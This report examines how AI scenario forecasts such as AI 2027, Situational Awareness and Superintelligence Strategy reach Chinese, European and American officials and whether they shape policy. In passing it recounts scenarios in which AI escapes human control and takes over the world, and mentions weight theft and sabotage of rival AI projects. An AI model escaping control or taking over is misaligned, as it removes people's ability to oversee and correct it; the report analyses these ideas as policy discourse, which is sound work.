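# Do Published AI Scenario Forecasts Inform or Influence Foreign Governments? The Risks of Disclosure and of Silence

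## What are AI scenario forecasts, and what could a foreign government learn from one?

An AI scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of how advanced AI may arrive, presented as either a plausible course of events or the most likely one. Since 2024 several such accounts, most of them American, have found large audiences. Strategic assessments, which are judgements about rivals' strengths, intentions and options, have appeared alongside them, some told as stories and some not. Nearly all of this writing discusses China, and nearly all of it is free to read online. The question for this report is whether foreign governments learn anything from it and whether they then behave differently.

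Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that some people think current models already qualify while others disagree, and he declined to take a side. Superintelligence, a more precise term, means AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every mental task. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that many scenario authors expect once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. A race here means a competition in which each side gives up safety or caution to arrive first, so two countries are not in a race just because both spend heavily on AI.

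### Six texts

The earliest of these forecasts, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), is a 165-page series of essays from June 2024 by a former OpenAI employee. It argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" and that superintelligence would soon follow and bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Aschenbrenner also expected the American government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

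In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrent modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI powers are already in this position.

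*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario, appeared a month later. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, from mid-2025 onwards. Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned the forecast into readable prose, summarised the plot in *Introducing AI 2027*: AI agents speed up AI research enough to set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, China steals the leading American model and stays nearly level, and both countries cut corners on safety.

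Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote two of the six. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, surveys the risks through a thought experiment in which 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and a national security adviser has to decide what to worry about. Amodei's first remedy for the danger of autocracies seizing power with AI was to sell China no chips. By September, the emphasis had shifted to slowing gains in capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for doing this in three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation in November.

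The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, between Amodei's two essays. It is another long scenario, but in this one the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, with checks that each side can trust, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

### Prediction and recommendation

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both start in the present and go forward year by year in great detail. But Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* to Lawfare as the group's best guess, at each point, about what would most likely happen next, whereas *AI 2040* "is not a prediction, it's a recommendation" and assumes that the government follows it. If events depart from *AI 2027*, the forecast was wrong, while a departure from *AI 2040* means that the advice was not taken. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, a news report on the plan, that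 it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that will probably not listen.

Even the prediction is easy to misread, and a foreign official who saw only the title *AI 2027* would have come away with too early a date. 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single likeliest one, and their median estimates were later. When a distribution has a long tail to the right, someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2027. Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In November 2025, more than seven months after the title began circulating, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings".

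A text presented as a recommendation can also contain forecasts. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, but it also forecasts what happens without a deal and sets out the alternatives it ranks lower. Kokotajlo explained these alternatives to Lawfare. Plan D is to race at full speed, Plan C is to slow down by a few months while keeping the lead over China, and Plan S is to shut everything down. Plan B is to slow down a little while also slowing China against its will, through measures ranging from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and physical strikes. A reader in Beijing could reasonably take more interest in Plan B than in the plan the report recommends.

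Strictly speaking, only *AI 2027* is entirely a scenario forecast. Aschenbrenner's essays are part forecast and part strategic assessment. *Superintelligence Strategy* and Amodei's two essays are assessments with advice, and *AI 2040* is advice written as a forecast.

### What the texts can convey

A scenario forecast can convey six things to a foreign government: how close the technology is, how much there is to gain from it, how dangerous it is, who leads, what the authors' side intends, and where that side is weak. A government with an intelligence service, a scientific establishment and AI companies of its own probably knows some of this already, and parts of it better than the authors do.

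Aschenbrenner's case that AGI is near rests on trends that anyone can look up. The computing power used in training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. Together they give a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four years, before counting the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. A ministry's own engineers can do this calculation. Aschenbrenner said he drew on public information, general knowledge of the field, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip, and only the gossip would be hard to get from abroad. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all publicly predicted AGI within five years. On this point, a foreign government mostly learns how confident someone else is, and why. There is also less left to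 forecast than there was, since by September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI's part in building the next generation of AI had been speeding up progress since the summer.

The Chinese government knows more than an American nonprofit does about China's side of the AI race. In their scenario for mid-2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave China about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power and put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the real gap was also around six months. The American side is harder for Beijing to judge because companies hold back unreleased models, but Kokotajlo and colleagues were also judging it from the outside. They observed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 competitive with one that OpenAI released the month before. They inferred that the true gap was wider than a month, since OpenAI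 had presumably had something comparable in-house for some time. DeepSeek's staff could easily have made the same inference.

Espionage cannot settle how much a country could gain from advanced AI or how dangerous it would be. An official may know everything about data centres and never have seriously considered that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, or that whoever did this first might gain a decisive military advantage. If a scenario forecast changes a government's mind, it will most likely be about these possibilities. This worry is called an attention hazard, a risk created by pointing someone to an idea they could have found but had not taken seriously. It is one kind of information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. How much of the risk remains is debatable, since the companies, as Kokotajlo remarked to Lawfare, announce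 on their own websites that they are trying to build superintelligence. A reader may also notice the potential gain and miss the danger. Aschenbrenner wrote one chapter on the unsolved problem of controlling superintelligent systems and another on why the free world must build them first, and a hurried reader could absorb only the second.

A foreign government would probably most like to learn about intentions, but these texts are poor evidence of them. None of the authors speaks for the American government. Amodei can make commitments for Anthropic, and he committed it to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors chose to do, but he cannot commit Washington. The signals are also mixed. His essay proposed global coordination but presented pacing as compatible with keeping the American lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the essay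 also contained a request to Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". This combination could be read as an opening bid for a deal or as a plan to slow down while staying ahead, and the text is consistent with both.

A foreign government could also read about weaknesses in AI companies' security. Aschenbrenner complained that the leading laboratories were handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". The AI Futures Project says on its *About Us* page that security at any AGI company is unlikely to become good enough to stop China in the near future. Such statements look more damaging than anything else in the forecasts, but a state with capable hackers can test the companies' security itself. It may be less sure how much a stolen model would help it. *AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its own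 research by nearly 50% by stealing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the fictional Agent-1. Although the figure is a guess about an imaginary product, it still gives a government a reason to attempt the theft.

### Reading, believing and acting

Claims that a forecast "influenced" a government usually conflate officials reading it, officials coming to believe it, and policy changing because of it. Each needs its own evidence. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, which is some evidence of readership in the American government but doesn't show what he thought of it. Readership is harder to establish among Chinese officials, though a translation or a citation in a state think tank's journal would be some evidence of it.

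An official in Beijing who reads a forecast might come to believe its claims about AI, or might dismiss superintelligence as a Californian fantasy but conclude that influential Americans believe in it and intend to get it first. Either belief could justify the same spending. A government that sincerely scoffs at a forecast in public may therefore still have learned something from it.

A forecast can affect what a ministry does even if nobody there has read it, because the ministry can respond to a newspaper summary or to an American policy that the forecast helped bring about. A ministry can also quote a forecast to support something it had already decided to do, which leaves records that make the forecast appear to have influenced the decision.

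The right measure of a forecast's influence on a government is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what the government did and what it would have done had the text not appeared. In *AI 2027*, China's leader responds to the growing race in mid-2026 by starting to nationalise AI research, and China builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Suppose Beijing had done this in June 2026. The scenario would have described the policy 14 months in advance, and someone would surely have credited or blamed it for the decision. But the prediction rested on the view that a shortage of chips and a widening American effort would push Beijing towards the policy. If those pressures would have produced the same decision in the same month, the counterfactual effect is zero, even if every member of the Politburo had read the scenario. If Beijing would have waited until September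 without the scenario, the effect was to bring the decision forward by three months.

The more accurate a forecast is, the harder it is to detect its influence, because the policy follows the forecast whether the forecast merely predicted it or helped prompt it. For example, in August 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario that predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports. The United States imposed them in late 2022, earlier than in the scenario. That order of events alone gives no reason to think that the officials who drafted the controls had seen the scenario.

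### Forecasts that change their own odds

A self-fulfilling forecast makes its own outcome more likely because people act on it. Critics of these texts worry, roughly, that when an American author predicts that China will race for superintelligence, Chinese officials will read that the prize is decisive and that Americans expect a race, and will put more money in. American officials will then see the money and conclude that the author was right. This can happen without anyone being foolish or hostile, and the result may be a race that neither government would have started unprompted. Deterrence is self-fulfilling in the same way, but with a more welcome result. If enough governments believe that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, they hold back from making one, and the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described becomes more real because they described it. In *The Adolescence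 of Technology*, Amodei also called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

A self-defeating forecast prompts people to prevent what it predicts, as when a flood warning leads a town to raise its levee. *AI 2027* was partly intended to work this way. It gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but the same page expresses hope for a broad conversation about how to steer towards positive futures. If that conversation went well, the darker of the scenario's two endings would be wrong. A plan such as *AI 2040* has no such tension because it is meant to come true, though it does require each government to believe that the other might sign.

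A forecast's prediction that China will steal a leading model's weights may encourage the theft, but it may also prompt the company that holds the weights to improve its security. Which effect is larger depends on who reads the prediction first and on whether the company or the intelligence service acts faster.

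## How do these forecasts reach foreign governments?

*AI 2027* went online on 3 April 2025. The next day AI Era, a technology account on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, published a long summary in Chinese. It soon appeared on two news sites, Sina Finance and the state media outlet The Paper. Popular summaries like this are the most visible way forecasts reach China. Governments can also learn of forecasts through their own collectors of foreign research, their expert advisers, their embassies, and unofficial meetings between scholars. Bloggers, scientific advisers and diplomats look for different things in a foreign text, so what an official hears about it depends on who passed it on.

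### Chinese media

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analyses 61 mainland Chinese sources on four of the six texts. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Text | Chinese sources | Likely readership | Share mentioning US-China competition | State-affiliated pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
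| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported | None |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported | A state-backed think tank |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% | The Paper |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% | The Paper |

All four texts appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and the big technology and finance outlets covered all of them. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The readership figures are estimates, and if they come from adding up views, someone who read five summaries is counted five times. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on *The Adolescence of Technology* drew nearly 280,000 views. Some of the interest was financial, and *Situational Awareness* had a second wave of coverage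 about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made a lot of money.

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the text. He also describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is a stronger claim, since a writer can summarise an essay faithfully without agreeing with it. Some individual items are better evidence of sympathy. For example, AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant" despite his stance on chip sales to China.

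A smaller study from April 2025, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, examined nine items, most of them from the first few days: the AI Era article, a Zhihu thread, two videos and five posts on blogs and social media. The Zhihu thread had about 155,000 views, but one video had 105 and one post had 24. The researchers found only one full Chinese translation, made with Google's Gemini model, which also had 105 views. Several items described the 71-page report as 76 pages long. Writers working independently would not all make the same mistake, so some were probably copying from each other, and the number of articles overstates how many people had read the original.

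The two studies show that Chinese people who follow technology can easily find these forecasts, that many do, and how Chinese writers edit them. Neither shows that an official read them. View counts don't record where readers work, and The Paper's involvement shows only that an editor at a state outlet ran an article that was already circulating, not that a ministry asked for a briefing. The limited coverage in state media doesn't show that officials ignored the forecasts either, because a ministry that took them seriously would have little reason to announce it in a newspaper. Neither study contains evidence as direct as the report that Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*.

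Popularity may also be a poor guide to official interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* attracted the least coverage of the four, yet it is the only one Duff found discussed at a state-backed think tank. An analyst there who writes memos for a ministry could matter more than a large audience on WeChat.

### What the Chinese versions leave out

Competition between the United States and China is central to all four texts, but only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. A much larger percentage of the articles on *AI 2027* mentioned it than of those on *The Adolescence of Technology*, but the counts are small, roughly a dozen articles against four. The percentages probably differ because the plot of *AI 2027* depends on the race, while Amodei's essay still makes sense without the paragraphs on China.

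The changes range from one replaced term to a missing storyline. A Chinese headhunting firm translated Amodei's essay and replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation that omits the paragraph singling out the party as a threat. AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* goes from automated programming in early 2026 to job losses in late 2026, skipping the months when China's leader starts to nationalise AI research. It also omits the theft of an American model. On the video site Bilibili, someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The excerpt stops before the section called "Race with China".

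A few writers kept the political parts of the scenario. The most faithful short retelling in the April 2025 study presented *AI 2027* as science fiction and included the model theft and Taiwan, but that post had only 24 views. Another blogger covered the theft and China's attempts to catch up, thinly disguising the country as "East Big". He may not live in China, since he used a blogging platform that is hard to run from there.

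Someone who read only the popular versions would therefore learn that well-informed Americans expect superintelligence soon and fear losing control of it. They would learn much less about the American expectation that China will race and steal, and critics of the forecasts worry mostly about the effect of that message.

People who read the English original do understand its message, and some resent it. Many commenters in the Zhihu thread objected to what they saw as anti-China bias. Some suspected that the authors were trying to influence American policy, and a few said that China should be more hawkish towards the United States or take back Taiwan. Neither study found anything closer to the reaction the critics fear, but these comments came from anonymous forum users in the first days after publication.

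Both studies attribute most of the cuts to self-censorship by writers and editors. Duff reasons that the originals are freely available and that some Chinese sources discuss China's role openly, which would be odd if the state had ordered the cuts. He adds that a technology audience may care more about technology than about geopolitics. A column in Taiwan's *Business Weekly*, which the columnist linked to in a reply to the April 2025 study, gives this second explanation some support. Published three weeks after *AI 2027*, it summarises Kokotajlo's forecasts and argues for steady funding of safety research, but it mentions China only as the target of American chip controls and leaves out the fictional Chinese company and its theft. Mainland censors have no say over a Taiwanese magazine, so a writer can leave out the rivalry for ordinary editorial reasons, though one column can't show how often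 that happens.

The April 2025 researchers also proposed using censorship as a signal of what China's leaders think. They expected that if the leaders came to see AGI as a national security matter, censors would block foreign forecasts more consistently, domestic discussion would become more uniform, and an official line on China's AI ambitions would emerge. *AI 2027* describes coup scenarios and a democratic revolution in China, yet it circulated freely there. The researchers suggested this could mean that the leaders did not yet see AGI that way.

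Readers who replied to the study offered more mundane explanations for why China had not blocked *AI 2027*. Chinese censors work from a list of banned sites and can take months to add even a popular one, so they may not have added it yet. A more sophisticated censor might also distinguish predicting a disaster from advocating it. And the leadership could be taking AGI very seriously while keeping its discussions off the public internet. Duff found that *AI 2027* was still accessible more than a year later, which weakens the explanation from slow censors. But a leadership that isn't interested and one that is interested but quiet could both leave it unblocked, so the absence of blocking is weak evidence in either direction.

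### State collection of foreign research

The Chinese government has a system that monitors foreign scientific literature around the clock, so it doesn't depend on WeChat to learn what is published abroad. Hannas and Chang (2019), analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, described the system as part of a programme to acquire foreign technology that dates from shortly after the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. The programme was meant to let China "leap past" basic research.

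A longer CSET study traces China's monitoring of open sources to statutes from 1958 and puts the workforce at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* gives a lower figure of more than 60,000 collectors and analysts, which may exclude field operatives. Open sources come first in Chinese intelligence, whereas in the United States they mainly support secret reporting. The Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence". According to CSET, the system helped China develop nuclear weapons, and the country's top leaders pay it close personal attention and rely on it for national decisions.

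Someone in a workforce of that size has probably read *AI 2027*, which is free, in English and about the technology that China most wants to master. This is an inference from the system's size and purpose, since the CSET work doesn't cover scenario forecasts. The system exists to track and transfer science and technology, and a speculative story about a fictional company contains no method that an engineer could copy, so an analyst might simply file it. With so many people collecting documents, the difficult step is getting one from an analyst to someone who makes decisions.

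The system's analysts can work from the English text, so the cuts in the popular versions limit what the Chinese public learns but not what the state can learn. If an American author discouraged a Chinese translation, the effect would be the same.

### Experts who advise regulators

The best evidence that foreign ideas about AI reach Chinese policy comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who worked backwards from finished regulations to find where their provisions came from. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the arrival of a new kind of app. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology then shape how officials understand the problem. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over solutions in a layer Sheehan calls the "world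 of ideas". Finally, ministries and party bodies write the rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and in AI regulation most of the activity has been in the last two.

Foreign debates enter Chinese policymaking through the "world of ideas", which includes the outside experts whom regulators consult. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that drafted the country's first AI rules, consulted them because it had limited technical and legal expertise in AI. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that a single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts, some of whom draft parts of the text. During the consultations on recommendation algorithms, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies. China then created a public registry of algorithms closely resembling it. The foreign influence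 is still uncertain, because Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, had been calling for such a registry since 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu.

Sheehan's strongest case concerns food delivery. Chinese sociologists, who often built on the work of American academics, studied how delivery apps treated their riders. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine used their research in a long article on riders who ran red lights to meet an algorithm's deadlines. The article caused a public outcry. The draft regulation of August 2021 included protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, and advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason for those protections.

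This example is good evidence of transmission because the provision had no obvious connection to the regulator's main concern, and people who were present named the text as its cause. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for a scenario forecast. Duff points to Sheehan's research as a possible mechanism and suggests that writers at AI Era and similar outlets may influence policymakers, but he identifies no adviser who took any of the four essays into a meeting.

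A distinctive term can also help show where an idea came from. The phrase "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before May 2020, when the research institute of the technology company Tencent proposed it as a more neutral name for deepfakes and other AI-generated content. By January 2022 it was in the title of a draft regulation. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is at least as distinctive, so its source would be fairly clear if it turned up in a Chinese ministry's documents, whereas a general statement that AI is advancing quickly could have come from many sources.

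The mechanism may not work as well for forecasts. Sheehan studied rules for consumer apps, where Xi had set a general direction and left the details to others. The room for debate in China shrinks as a subject becomes more politically sensitive. Whether to race the United States to superintelligence is an extremely sensitive question, and an internet regulator and its panel of law professors would not decide it.

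Scientists with access to the leadership are a more plausible channel for that kind of question. The main example in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) is Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory and sits on several high-level advisory bodies. As of August 2024, he was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2021, three years before *Situational Awareness*, he argued in a co-written paper on the risks of AGI that without countermeasures an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo may have added to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but they didn't introduce it to China's senior scientific advisers.

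Gao's case also shows how much an adviser's own judgement matters. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, argued there that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety. A leader who asked both men about *AI 2027* would probably have heard different opinions of it.

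Translation can also change the message. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials have used it for anything from a model that escapes human control to a chatbot that answers a question about politics. Ministry officials can therefore read an accurately translated American warning about AI safety as a point about censorship or national security.

### Unofficial dialogues between scholars

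Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. In unofficial dialogues like these, scholars and former officials can discuss what their governments will not, and then brief people at home. The participants are well placed to do so. Besides Yao, they include Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

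Singer and his co-authors interviewed dozens of people about how this circle came to found the China AI Safety and Development Association. Some of the members had worried about catastrophic risk for years. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed international statements on the risk of extinction from AI, and that November the Chinese government sent a delegation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark joined Chinese researchers on a panel at a conference in Beijing, and several of them responded to his remarks by saying they would like a Chinese institute too. The association launched in Paris in February 2025.

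The idea travelled from foreign scientists to Chinese scientists, and then to a body whose leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues call this a case of ideas spreading between political systems without any formal international institution. They are more cautious about whether the government shares the fear that inspired the association. The association mainly represents China abroad and doesn't appear set up to test Chinese models, and they think official backing probably came mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

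The joint statements deal with loss of control, malicious use and lines that developers should not cross. They don't cover who is ahead or what the winner of a race could do to the loser, so the safety dialogues are a good channel for a scenario forecast's warnings but a poor one for its strategic claims. *Superintelligence Strategy* would fit more naturally in the long-running talks on AI and national security between Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University and American think tanks.

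The routes also feed into one another. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, another Chinese scientist active in these dialogues, appeared on a panel about existential risk hosted by US senator Bernie Sanders. Duff found that a prominent Chinese commentary, published afterwards on several sites, emphasised Sanders's concerns and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. He concludes that organisers of official and unofficial talks can probably skip the basics, at least with participants who follow technology.

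### Embassies

China's Ministry of Science and Technology has more than 140 "science and technology diplomats" in embassies and consulates across 52 countries. They publish a monthly bulletin of opportunities for Chinese firms. In *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) counted 642 projects in the issues from 2015 to 2020, at 335 companies, universities and other targets. The projects ranged from implantable chip vaccines to an automatic floor-cleaning machine. About half involved biotechnology or AI, and fewer than 12% were in the United States. Chinese firms later acquired the technology from 14 of 30 randomly sampled companies.

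The diplomats were helping firms at home find something to license, buy or invest in. A forecast offers none of these, so it doesn't belong in the bulletin. Some of the same diplomats also follow scientific breakthroughs in their host countries, and one of them could easily have sent *AI 2027* home with a covering note. An embassy's political staff would be even more likely to report on a text that people in Washington were discussing. Governments don't publish their diplomatic cables, so outsiders can't check whether any embassy did so.

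### Europe and Britain

The clearest case of AI forecasts reaching a foreign leader comes from the European Union and involves remarks by company executives. In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. She argued that the next budget would need to respond quickly. According to The National (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said she had based the new date on statements by Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

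The Commission President repeated a prediction, apparently believed it and drew a conclusion about public money, which is more than anyone has documented for a Chinese official. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that more than 70 scientists had asked her to retract the claim, and the number later passed 200. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that such speculation has entered policy. It quotes the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, so much of this criticism comes from one campaign. The plan's wording shows that the Commission took the idea of AGI seriously, but not that it would otherwise have spent less on data centres.

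Detailed scenarios have reached Europe less directly, through researchers who write for policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios for decision-makers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers drew early ideas from the scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, particularly on the supply of computing power and competition between organisations. They also got informal feedback through contact with the *AI 2027* project.

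Kokotajlo wrote out one most likely story, but this team started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

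One of the combinations the European team discarded was an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. The team reasoned that governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a national security priority unless AI was speeding up its own development. *AI 2027*, an American forecast, links automated research and rivalry in much the same way. The European team may well have reached that view independently, but an official who reads their scenarios encounters one of the American forecast's main assumptions without reading that forecast.

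The British government published its own scenarios for 2030 while the European project was under way, and it also built them by combining key uncertainties. Britain had made the risks of the most advanced AI the main subject of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, before any of the six texts existed, so its interest in those risks can't have started with them. Duff's study is the clearest evidence that a British official has read the later forecasts closely, though he did it on sabbatical and not on instructions from London.

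## Can a forecast start a race by persuading the author's own government?

A forecast can also affect a foreign government through the policies of the author's own government. Suppose an American author predicts that China will race for superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the world. Officials in Washington believe the prediction, fund a national AGI project and tighten export controls. Chinese officials see the project and the controls, conclude that the United States wants a decisive advantage, and start a project of their own. Keeping the forecast out of China would not prevent this.

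Beijing would also have more reason to respond to the project than to the text, because spending tens of billions of dollars is some evidence of what a government intends, whereas an essay commits nobody. *AI 2027* attributes China's decision to nationalise AI research to party hawks who are alarmed by the race itself, not by an American forecast.

A real forecast could have started a race this way only if it changed American policy and Beijing then responded to that change. There is good evidence that American officials read these forecasts and that Beijing responds to American policy, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts changed American policy.

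### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This is the best candidate for a race policy inspired by a forecast, and it is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the Commission's annual report to Congress. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX Rating". Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, explained in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that this rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells but would not let it seize private property.

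The proposal resembles the government AGI project that Aschenbrenner expected, which would absorb the leading AI companies (Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed his essay around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told the magazine that he had expected "some general or national security person" to read it and decide that it required action. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before the essay made it mainstream.

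The recommendation doesn't seem to have come from the Commission's own research. Ball found no other mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project in the report, which runs to nearly 800 pages and has a detailed section on AI. He thought the passage read as if it had been inserted, perhaps to test the public's reaction. The chapter drew on a February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, held four months before the essay appeared. Aschenbrenner's essay therefore can't have started the Commission's interest in AI as a field of competition, though it may have started its interest in AGI.

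One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, has said that the proposal was his. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table" that they should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. He also believed that everyone was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He mentioned no essay or forecast, but this is only weak evidence against a link, because in the published interview Axios did not ask him where he got the idea.

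The wording doesn't show whether the recommendation drew on Aschenbrenner either. Unlike "deep synthesis", "Manhattan Project" doesn't identify a source, because Americans routinely use it to describe any large and urgent state programme. The recommendation contains neither Aschenbrenner's more distinctive terms, such as "situational awareness" or "trillion-dollar cluster", nor his argument that AGI is near.

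The evidence linking the two texts, then, is their timing, their resemblance, and the fact that many officials had seen the earlier one. By November at least one commissioner had probably read the essay or heard its argument from someone who had. But Kuiken could have given the same reasons without it. In May 2025 he told a Washington audience that he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). An official who starts from that assumption does not need a forecast to favour a race, and nothing China shows in public is likely to change his mind.

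The Commission can only recommend policies, not adopt them, and Axios reported in February 2025 that its members were still circulating the report while Congress concentrated on the budget. The US government has also been selective about Aschenbrenner's advice, and Dubach points out that American chip exports to the Gulf states went against it. If officials used the parts of the essay that suited them and ignored the rest, the essay may have given them arguments without changing what they wanted to do.

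### Vice President Vance and the pause

The evidence that an American leader read *AI 2027* is stronger, because he said so. In May 2025 JD Vance spoke about AI with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had already interviewed Kokotajlo. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" In that case, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

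The blogger SE Gyges, in an exchange with a LessWrong user called S.K., took this answer as proof that *AI 2027* had failed. If the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, Gyges argued, it had instead left the vice president thinking that a pause might lose an arms race. Another participant considered it a considerable achievement for one piece of writing that Vance did not dismiss a pause at once, since American policymakers had spent more than a decade assuming that the country must beat China in every new technology. Gyges replied that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, they will always choose beating China.

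Vance may have held this view before *AI 2027* appeared, though both sides assume that the scenario shaped his answer. In February 2025, two months before its publication, he told the AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His fear also doesn't match the scenario's plot. As S.K. pointed out, China refuses to pause in both endings. In the ending where the United States slows down anyway, its researchers learn to control their AI, and in the ending where it races, AI takes over the world. A close reader would have concluded that racing was the greater danger, so Vance either drew a different lesson from the story or already held his view.

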